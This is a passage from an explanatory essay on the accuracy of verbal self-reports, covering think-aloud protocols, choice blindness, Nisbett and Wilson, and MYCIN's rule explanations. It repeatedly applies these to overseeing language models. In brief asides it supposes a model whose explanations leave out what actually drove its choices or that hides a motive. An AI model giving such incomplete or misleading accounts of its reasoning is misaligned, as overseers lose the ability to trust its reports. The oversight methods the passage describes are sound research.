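These two experiments asked people to look back and describe their strategies, so they don't really contradict Ericsson and Simon. In reply to this line of research, Ericsson (2002) pointed out that the theory's recommended procedures encourage people to express their thoughts freely. But Schooler and colleagues' third and fourth experiments used ordinary thinking aloud, with instructions not to plan what to say. Talking still impaired performance on insight problems and had almost no effect on problems that people could solve step by step. In the fourth experiment, the gap was 35% on insight problems and less than 2% on the others.

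One group in that experiment also received a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach. In this group, people who talked still did worse on insight problems, and they now did worse on the step-by-step problems too, by 29%. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people search their memories for a trick, which is hard to put into words. That is plausible, but they hadn't predicted this result, and the experiment had only 80 usable participants.

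The evidence from later studies is weaker. One, which used three classic insight problems, found no overshadowing. In another, people who thought aloud eventually solved as many problems as those who didn't, but there was some evidence that they lagged behind until at least halfway through the available time. Speaking may therefore delay some insights without preventing them. The same study found that blocking inner speech, for example by having people repeat a sound, helped them reach insights.

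The disagreement matters beyond a few trick questions, because even if speaking does no harm, there is good evidence that speech often leaves out the decisive step in an insight. Durkin noticed in 1937 that people usually went quiet just before a solution came to them. Metcalfe and Wiebe later found that people could tell when they were close to solving an ordinary analytic problem but had little idea how close they were to an insight. A protocol that is accurate about everything except the decisive step may mislead overseers more than any other kind.

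### Safeguards

Protocol analysts try to collect reports during a task, or immediately after a short one, and they keep their prompts neutral. Choi and Arguello's moderator said only "please keep talking". Asking "Why did you do that?" would have called for an explanation and moved the report to Level 3. Even a neutral prompt may do harm. Schooler and colleagues prompted people after 15 seconds of silence, which might have interrupted the pauses that Durkin had noticed.

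Having two people code the material independently guards against an analyst who finds what they were hoping for. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree 90% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Choi and Arguello calculated kappa when they sorted participants' written comments into 21 categories. It was above 0.8 for ten categories, between 0.6 and 0.8 for another ten, and below 0.6 for one. High agreement shows that the coders read the comments in the same way, but not that the comments were true.

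To check a subject's account, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the subject says. Some of it comes from the task. If a puzzle has thousands of possible wrong turns and the subject describes one that explains their next three moves, they probably didn't invent it. Response times can rule out some accounts. Someone who claims to have gone through ten steps in one second is more likely describing how the task is supposed to work than what they did. Eye movements can show whether a person who talks about the L's is looking at the column that contains them. A. W. Winikoff, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, wrote a thesis on using eye movements alongside protocols.

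Psychologists could not run the most direct check, which was to change one number in Subject 3's short-term memory and see whether the answer changed. Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of check on a model by changing a carry it had written.

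## Stockings and swapped photographs: when people misreport their own reasons

Because psychologists could not change a thought in someone's memory, they changed something about the situation instead. If the change affected what people did, and nobody mentioned it when asked for their reasons, their explanations must have been incomplete. Anthropic's researchers used the same logic when they planted hints in multiple-choice questions.

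Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence of this kind from other people's experiments and ran several of their own. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had argued that people know more than they can tell, because they can do things they can't describe. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people also tell more than they know, because they give reasons for their behavior without knowing what caused it.

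### Four identical pairs of stockings

In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They said which pair was the best quality and explained their choice. All four pairs were identical. The 1977 paper mentions only that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the full figures from a later article by Wilson and Nisbett:

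| Position | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Far left | 12% |
| Centre left | 17% |
| Centre right | 31% |
| Far right | 40% |

Nobody mentioned position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells. They also found it when 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

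Psychologists don't agree on the cause either. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people might have held off on choosing the first items they saw. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that which hand people use often matters more. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima's group, people picked goods from the shelves of a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to use a particular hand. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63% from the leftmost. Other studies have found that people prefer the middle, or that they favour the right only when they are in a hurry. Position can affect choices, but the direction of the effect depends on the setting.

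### The swinging cord

In an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931, two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. Maier asked people to tie the ends together, and whenever they succeeded he asked them to find a different way. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds.

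When Maier asked how they got the idea, people said things like "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing. Maier had also shown some people a hint he knew was useless, a weight twirling on a cord, before giving them the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

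### Explanations that anyone could have given

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly make someone behave that way. A twirling weight seems likely to inspire the idea of a pendulum. The knit and weave of stockings seem like good reasons to prefer them, while their position on a table does not. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party may think about why people enjoy parties, decide that they liked the guests, and check only that their worst enemies weren't there.

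Explanations of this kind are often correct because many common beliefs about behaviour are correct, but an outsider with the same beliefs should be right just as often. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

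| Quality | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three qualities, the readers were mostly wrong, in the same way as the observers.

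Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, under which a correct explanation counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Overseers could apply this test to a language model by asking a second model to guess the first one's reasoning from the question and answer alone. If the guesses were as accurate as the first model's own account, overseers would learn no more from the account than from the guesses.

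### What the critics disputed

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Peter White made the same complaint in the 1980s. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. The correlations in the table are unreliable because each one compares only five pairs of averages. With so few pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The readers could have had a fair amount of insight and still produced figures near zero.

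*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises Nisbett and Wilson for reviewing earlier research selectively and for treating the similarity between people's explanations and observers' as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, one by remembering and the other by guessing. This explains the similarity well when both are right, but less well when both make the same mistakes, as the readers and observers apparently did.

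Some explanations that look wrong may also be right. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Students rarely mentioned the cues when explaining their answers, and instead said, for example, that their mother used Tide. But about half of those who gave the expected word would presumably have given it without a cue, so their explanations might have been accurate.

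Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that researchers can show an influence was unconscious only if they ask about whatever actually drove the decision, and that the stocking study fails this criterion. If shoppers compared the pairs from left to right and switched whenever the next one seemed no worse, position would affect their choice only through those comparisons. A shopper who said that the last pair seemed better made would then be describing the decision correctly.

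Ericsson and Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people afterwards what caused their behaviour, instead of asking what they were thinking at the time. This is a good defence of thinking aloud, but even an accurate account of someone's thoughts can leave out an important cause of what they did. A shopper who thought aloud at the table might have talked honestly about softness and weave, but wouldn't have mentioned the stockings' position, because the shopper wasn't thinking about it.

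### Reasons for choices that people never made

The stocking experiment compares groups, so it can't show that any particular shopper's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. In some rounds, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give them the photograph they had turned down instead.

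Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but still missed most of them. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the trick with 80 more people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

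Three raters scored the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and those of choices people had never made. Some reasons could apply only to the substituted photograph, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as a reason. Others fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to match to either photograph.

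The experiment shows that an explanation can sound confident and detailed and still describe a choice that the person didn't make. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, the results also cast doubt on people's explanations of their real choices. That reading is too strong, because the experimenter had just given the participants false evidence about what they chose, which doesn't normally happen. Some philosophers also argue that the swap may change a person's preference, in which case their reasons could be true of the new preference even though they don't realise it is new.

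### Noticing without saying so

Participants might also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) reports two computer-based experiments that tested this. In 16 of the 30 rounds, participants made their choice, looked at a picture for five seconds and explained why they had chosen it. Eight of those rounds involved a swap. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the swapped pairs.

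| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps that participants reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that they identified later | 83% | 29% |

In the first experiment, ten people never reported a swap at the time. Nine of them said afterwards they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with the wrong picture and given reasons for choosing it. People's pupils also widened after a swap, a sign of surprise, whether or not they reported it.

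The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. Participants later failed to identify most of the face swaps they hadn't reported, so the evidence that they had noticed them comes largely from pupil measurements. Grassi and colleagues also accept that their findings may not fully apply to the card trick, where speaking up means questioning the person across the table. Politeness can't fully explain choice blindness either. In a thesis on the subject, Vogel found that people still miss false feedback when the experimenters have told them to look for it.

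Neither explanation makes the reports more trustworthy. Someone who notices the swap and defends the choice anyway is knowingly giving a false account. But a person who noticed still has the information, and better questioning might bring it out.

### Running a sugar factory

People can also have a skill without being able to explain it. In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent published an experiment in which people ran a simulated sugar factory, choosing the number of workers in each round to keep output at a target. The computer calculated the result with a rule that the participants didn't know:

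new output = 2 × workers − previous output + a random amount

Output is in thousands of tons, workers are in hundreds, and the random amount is −1, 0 or 1. If we ignore the random amount, 700 workers produce 8,000 tons after a round of 6,000. If the manager keeps those 700 workers, output falls back to 6,000 in the next round. The rule is hard to spot because no number of workers always produces the same output.

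With practice, people got better at hitting the target but not at answering questions about how the factory worked. Telling them how to control it improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk while they worked.

Later researchers questioned whether the skill was inexpressible. A person who hits the target early keeps seeing the same few situations, so they may do badly on questions about other situations because they have never met them. Other work found that people could answer more of the questions after much longer practice. Participants might also have remembered what worked in particular situations without learning a general rule. Someone who fails to state the rule may therefore still have useful things to report if asked about situations they have seen.

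### Better questions

Petitmengin and her co-workers thought that people in the photograph experiment did badly because nobody had helped them remember. For *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), they repeated the experiment with 30 students. They planned three swaps for each student but stopped early if the student openly noticed one. For two of the planned swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. For the other, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the choice.

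This technique is called an elicitation interview. The interviewer never asks "why", because that invites people to justify themselves. The student first tries to hear the experimenter's voice again and picture the two faces as they first appeared. The interviewer then asks neutral questions, such as what happened next or how the student went about looking at a face, and leads the student back to the moment whenever they drift into general remarks. Some students described comparing features one by one, as in a spot-the-difference puzzle. Others had imagined meeting the woman and considered how they would feel.

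Students detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews (20 of 25 trials), compared with 33% without them (16 of 48), even though the photograph had been out of sight for much longer in the interview trials. Elsewhere, the paper gives the totals as 24 and 46 trials.

The improvement is large but less impressive than it first appears. Only eight of the 20 detections happened as soon as the student turned the photograph over. The other 12 emerged in questioning at the end, often after the experimenter had revealed the trick. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings to make sure she or he hadn't suggested anything about the faces, but an interviewer who didn't know would have been a better safeguard. The study also had no comparison group that spent half an hour thinking about the photographs in some other way.

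More importantly, a student can detect a swap by remembering the face without knowing why they chose it. The interviewers repeatedly asked students to picture the faces, so it isn't surprising that students remembered them better. This better memory doesn't support Petitmengin and colleagues' conclusion that the students' descriptions of how they chose must also be reliable because they draw on the same memories. The people in the stocking study had the stockings in front of them and still didn't know what had influenced their choice.

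A detailed account isn't proof either. The interviews produced an average of about 2,900 words each, compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations. Three of the interviews that didn't lead to detection were especially detailed and consistent, which Petitmengin and colleagues take as a sign of authenticity. They may have been authentic, but the quality of the account evidently didn't depend on whether the student could recognise the wrong photograph.

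*First-person access to decision-making using micro-phenomenological self-inquiry* (2021) describes a version without an interviewer, in which untrained people questioned themselves using a written guide. This version did not reproduce the original study's improvement. The guide might have been a poor substitute for an interviewer, people might need training to use it, or the original study might have been flawed. Another trial with live interviewers who don't know which photographs are swapped would help distinguish between these explanations.

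The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed Descriptive Experience Sampling, in which people report what they experienced without being asked what caused it. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments during their everyday lives. They note down what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them within a day. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in only about a quarter of the sampled moments. In about a fifth, students reported a definite thought that involved neither words nor images. If those reports are right, some human thinking doesn't occur in words that a person could read out.

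But it's hard to know whether they are right, because no instrument can confirm that someone had a wordless thought at a particular moment. The short delay and the narrow question remove two common sources of error, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who debated the method with Hurlburt in a book they co-wrote, still doubted much of what even careful participants said.

### Checks that don't depend on the speaker

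A fluent explanation needs the same outside checks as a verbal protocol. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest tracking eye movements, which would show whether a student who claims to have started with the left-hand photograph did so. Maier's useless hint is another good check, because a person who credits something that had no effect is probably guessing.

Overseers can plant useless hints for a language model too. They can also rerun the model, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different shoppers. An overseer can give the model the same options hundreds of times in different orders and measure how much position affects its choices. If the effect is large and the model's explanations mention only quality, the overseer knows they are incomplete.

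## MYCIN: an expert's rules without the reasons behind them

The shoppers in the stocking study gave reasons that left out what had influenced them. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers began developing in 1972 to advise physicians on infections, had almost the opposite problem. It recorded the rules it applied, so it could accurately report how it had reached its advice, but it couldn't explain why those rules were good medicine.

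### Rules from two physicians

MYCIN was an expert system that stored most of its medical knowledge as if-then rules. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the early rules came from meetings between Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who was also studying AI, and two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. Shortliffe quickly put the physicians' rules into a working prototype so they could see the consequences and correct the rules. The team had considered a network of linked facts, but the physicians found rules easier to understand. By 1979, MYCIN had 450 rules and tables, according to *Tutoring from MYCIN's Knowledge Base*.

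Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a simple one, Rule 009:

- If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain),
- and the organism is round,
- then conclude, with a certainty of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

The number is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the laboratory was sure of the stain but only 0.7 sure of the shape, the rule would support *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A second rule supporting *Neisseria* at 0.5 would close half of the remaining gap to 1, giving 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78.

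MYCIN chose which rules to try by working backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. If the goal was to identify an organism, the program found the rules that could identify it and checked their conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal. When no rule could settle a condition, the program asked the user.

### Asking WHY and HOW

In one consultation, the user typed WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question about whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. According to MYCIN's reply, the answer would help determine the organism's category, and the program had already established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, MYCIN would apply Rule 037 and conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes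 *E. coli*.

The user typed WHY again. MYCIN replied that it needed the category to identify the organism, and displayed Rule 003, which would use the category. The user then typed HOW to ask where the point about oxygen had come from, and MYCIN cited Rule 027. When the user asked the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered.

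These answers came from what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each entry recorded a goal, the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. MYCIN's programmers built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it had used into English. Maier's subjects credited a useless hint, but MYCIN had no way to credit a rule that had played no part.

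Users evidently wanted such explanations. *Explanation as a Topic* mentions a later survey in which 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for this kind of program.

### How MYCIN compared with specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose the patients from hospital records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

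Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
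|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford faculty specialist | 42.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better, but it clearly performed at their level. The raters often disagreed with each other. For one case, MYCIN and four of the eight raters prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

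The raters saw only the prescriptions, so the study couldn't show whether MYCIN's rules had good reasons behind them. That became a practical problem when William Clancey, a doctoral student on the project, tried to use the rules to teach medical students.

### A student with the right idea

Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON, which discussed cases with students and compared their answers with MYCIN's. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986), he describes a session that changed his view of the rules. A student suggested that *Neisseria* might have caused a patient's meningitis and gave the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence, even though one of MYCIN's rules linked *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55.

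GUIDON rejected the answer because MYCIN hadn't yet established the rule's other conditions and so had drawn no conclusion. The rule didn't mark age as the condition with the medical connection to *Neisseria*. Another rule linked a different bacterium to alcoholic patients over 17, but it included age only to keep the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. MYCIN represented both age conditions the same way, although a physician could immediately tell that they served different purposes.

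### The tetracycline rule

The best-known example in Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight (seven in some versions). The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth, which people want to avoid. MYCIN's rule contained only the age and the prohibition. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that when he joined the project he understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct.

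The missing reason matters most when someone should break the rule. If a young child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, a physician can decide that stained teeth are an acceptable side effect. MYCIN's rule did not state whether the danger to the child was cosmetic or fatal.

The same limitation affects diagnosis. Clancey describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to the coast, so patients could catch it without travelling. A physician who knows how the infection spreads can work this out, but a program that only associates the disease with travel can't.

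MYCIN's explanations described completely and accurately what the program did, but they didn't include the reasons it was right to do it. A language model's chain of thought can have the same gap even when it is perfectly faithful. If a model writes that a patient is six and should therefore not have tetracycline, an overseer knows which fact mattered but not whether the rule is sound. Unlike MYCIN's users, the overseer can ask the model about the chemistry behind the rule and check its answer in a textbook. A correct answer wouldn't prove that the chemistry had influenced the advice, but it would help the overseer decide whether to follow the advice. To find out whether the model had a hidden motive, the overseer would still need evidence of what it actually did.

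### Why the reasons were missing

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they evidently weren't reporting steps they normally went through. They had little need to go through those steps each time, because tetracycline affects teeth the same way in every patient. Some may never have learned the full explanation.

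A helpful reason may be false. Medical students had long learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but Clancey thought it was still a useful mnemonic. Someone who collected reasons from physicians might therefore also collect false explanations that only help people remember the rules.

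It's also unclear how much explanation is enough. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds, which few physicians need. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can stain children's teeth, because they already understand why that is undesirable.

By 1978, some of MYCIN's rules had notes giving a justification and references to medical papers. People could read the notes, but the program couldn't use them in its reasoning.

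### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey concluded that three kinds of knowledge were missing from the rules or hidden in the way the authors had arranged them:

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In the tetracycline example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | How facts and conclusions are grouped | Age is one of several facts about a patient that can rule out a drug |
| Strategy | When to consider something, and in what order | Check for reasons against a drug when choosing treatment |
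| Support | Why the rule holds | The drug binds to growing teeth and discolours them |

MYCIN lacked some surprisingly basic structure, such as a record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Its questions could include whether a patient's immune system was weakened, and it could use a low white blood cell count as evidence for certain infections. But the rule about the count linked it directly to the bacteria, without recording that a low count is a sign of weakened immunity.

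Much of MYCIN's diagnostic strategy was implicit in the order of each rule's conditions. A typical rule first checked whether the patient had meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and only then whether there were signs of a particular bacterium. This is a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis, but MYCIN couldn't explain why it followed that order.

The order of MYCIN's questions sometimes had no medical purpose. When several rules could settle the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them, so its questions could jump from crowded housing to alcoholism to whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If a student asked why one question came before another, the correct answer was often that its rule had been entered earlier. An accurate trace would reproduce this order, and a student could mistake it for expert reasoning.

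According to Clancey, the certainty factors also generally reflected both how likely a diagnosis was and how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. Someone reading a rule couldn't tell whether a high number meant that the disease was common or that missing it would be dangerous.

### What NEOMYCIN rebuilt

Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a new version of the program that separated much of this knowledge into an explicit classification of diseases and rules for causes, evidence and symptoms that should raise the possibility of a disease. For example, a stiff neck with a headache would make the program consider meningitis before it had checked for any infection.

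NEOMYCIN stored its strategy as metarules, which were rules about how to use the medical knowledge and did not name any disease. Under one metarule, if two diseases under consideration differed in some respect, such as how they progressed, the program should ask a question that would distinguish them. When a user asked why it had requested a piece of information, NEOMYCIN could explain both its plan and the medical rule.

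Much of the strategy came from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Clancey and Reed Letsinger recorded him in interviews and in class, where he often interrupted students to comment on their approach. He told one to begin with a few general questions "rather than zeroing in". Experts can evidently put some of their strategy into words, especially if they are used to teaching. But to reorganise the existing rules, the team also needed many hours with the people who had written them.

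In early runs, NEOMYCIN reached results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions. Clancey and Letsinger report no blinded test like the one Yu and colleagues ran, so these runs are much weaker evidence of medical quality.

NEOMYCIN did little to supply the kind of reasons that the tetracycline rule lacked. Clancey concentrated on structure and strategy, and tried to avoid what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations". The program stored the reasons for its rules only as text, so it could display them but not use them to decide when to break a rule.

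There was a good argument for not making the program reason through every cause. Many of the intermediate steps can't be observed. Physicians often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it, so asking about its route first wouldn't help identify it. Reasoning from first principles every time would also make a student slow. Experts use short rules because they work, and return to the theory when a case is unusual or they need to check that everything fits.

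### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Other teams had similar trouble getting knowledge out of experts. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "knowledge engineering" for this work, called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in building such systems. Peter Jackson's textbook on expert systems gives an estimate of two to five rules or similar items per day of interviews. At that rate, 450 rules would take 90 to 225 working days, not counting time for corrections.

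The psychologist Paul Johnson described a "paradox of expertise", in which people become less aware of what they know as they get better at using it. Ericsson and Simon's theory of verbal reports predicts this effect too. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Hoffman compared ways of questioning experts by counting how many new, informative statements each produced per minute. Open-ended interviews produced few. Structured interviews produced more, as did tasks that forced experts to work with limited information or on unusually hard cases.

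Later researchers counted what experts leave out. Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California (2014) recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons:

| Type of step | Number on the list | Average share the surgeons left out |
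|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

These surgeons were trying to teach, so they had good reason to be thorough. In separate interviews, they mentioned 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% after structured questioning, which recovered about two fifths of the missing steps. The study was very small, and its list could not include any step that all the surgeons left out, so they may have omitted more than these figures show.

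By 1993, Clancey thought that he and his colleagues had been building new models of medicine with the physicians, not simply copying down what they knew. He had rejected the idea, implied by the word "bottleneck," that the knowledge was already complete in the expert's head and only had to be extracted. If he was right, some of the reasons missing from MYCIN couldn't have come from better interviews, because no expert had them ready to give. Other researchers avoided interviews by having programs find the rules in past cases.

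### Whether experts follow rules at all

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a more basic objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that experts no longer follow the rules they learned as beginners. With experience, people come to recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and respond without working anything out. When an engineer asks experts for their rules, they go back to the ones they learned as beginners. A program built from those rules might be competent, the brothers argued, but wouldn't match an expert.

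As evidence, they described an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own. This suggests that strong players don't need to reason deliberately about every move, but a result from one player is weak evidence. It also doesn't rule out Ericsson and Simon's explanation, that practice makes the steps too fast and automatic to report. Under either explanation, experts could say little about how they reach their decisions.

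Researchers can look inside a neural network for the hidden steps. Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B works out months by adding numbers, a rule-like procedure that nobody wrote into the program. A system that learned from experience can evidently contain something close to a rule, even if it can't state the rule.

Builders of expert systems could reply to the Dreyfuses that their programs worked. MYCIN did as well as Stanford's specialists on difficult cases, and from 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based program called R1 to work out the components for customers' computer orders. These successes count against the brothers' prediction because they show that rules can be enough for expert performance in a narrow field, but they don't show that experts use the same rules. When Clancey and Letsinger looked at records of experts working on the same cases as MYCIN, they found that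 the experts organised and used their knowledge differently from the program. Overseers who summarised a language model's decisions as readable rules would face the same uncertainty, because the rules could reproduce the model's answers without describing how it reached them.

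## Soybeans and thyroid tests: recovering expertise from cases instead of interviews

If experts can't fully state their rules, a program may still find rules in the decisions they have made. Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky tested this at the University of Illinois in a study of soybean disease, published in 1980. They wrote one set of diagnostic rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnosed disease. A program called AQ11 derived a second set from plants that pathologists had diagnosed.

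### Two sets of rules for the same diseases

The study covered 15 diseases. AQ11 learned from 290 plants, and the researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 others. They described each plant by 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and whether the leaves had spots.

Programs of this type start with one plant that has a given disease and look for a combination of conditions that fits it but doesn't fit plants with other diseases. They set aside every plant that the combination covers and repeat the search with the rest. The finished rule joins the combinations with "or". Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, print the induced rule for purple seed stain. One of its two branches has only three conditions:

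- the leaves are normal,
- the seeds are abnormal,
- and the seeds are of normal size.

The other branch has eight conditions, including discoloured seeds.

The pathologists' rules distinguished the main signs of a disease from signs that supported the diagnosis. For powdery mildew, the main signs were abnormal leaves, mildew growing on their upper surface, and a date in August or September. Low rainfall and a normal or high temperature were supporting signs. The main signs counted for 80% of the score and the supporting signs for 20%.

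Michalski and colleagues work through an example in which a plant has all three main signs of powdery mildew in August, after normal rainfall and temperatures. Only one of the two supporting signs is present, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79. The program diagnoses powdery mildew but lists downy mildew as an alternative, because it includes any disease within 0.2 of the top score.

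The two sets of rules performed as follows on the 340 test plants:

| | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules almost always listed the right disease as a possibility but were much worse at ranking it first. The pathologists had evidently described each disease well enough to recognise it but not to tell it from similar ones, and their past diagnoses contained information that these descriptions lacked.

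### Doubts about the comparison

The program gave a diagnosis only if the score passed a threshold, which was 0.65 for the pathologists' rules and 0.80 for the induced ones. Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, objects that these unequal thresholds make it impossible to tell how much better induction was, and he has grave doubts about statistical significance. Neither objection seems enough to explain the result. A threshold can remove a diagnosis but can't change which disease scores highest. The pathologists' rules left only 2.1% of plants undiagnosed, so a lower threshold could have raised their score by at most about two percentage points. The gap was 26 points, or about 88 plants, too large to put down to chance.

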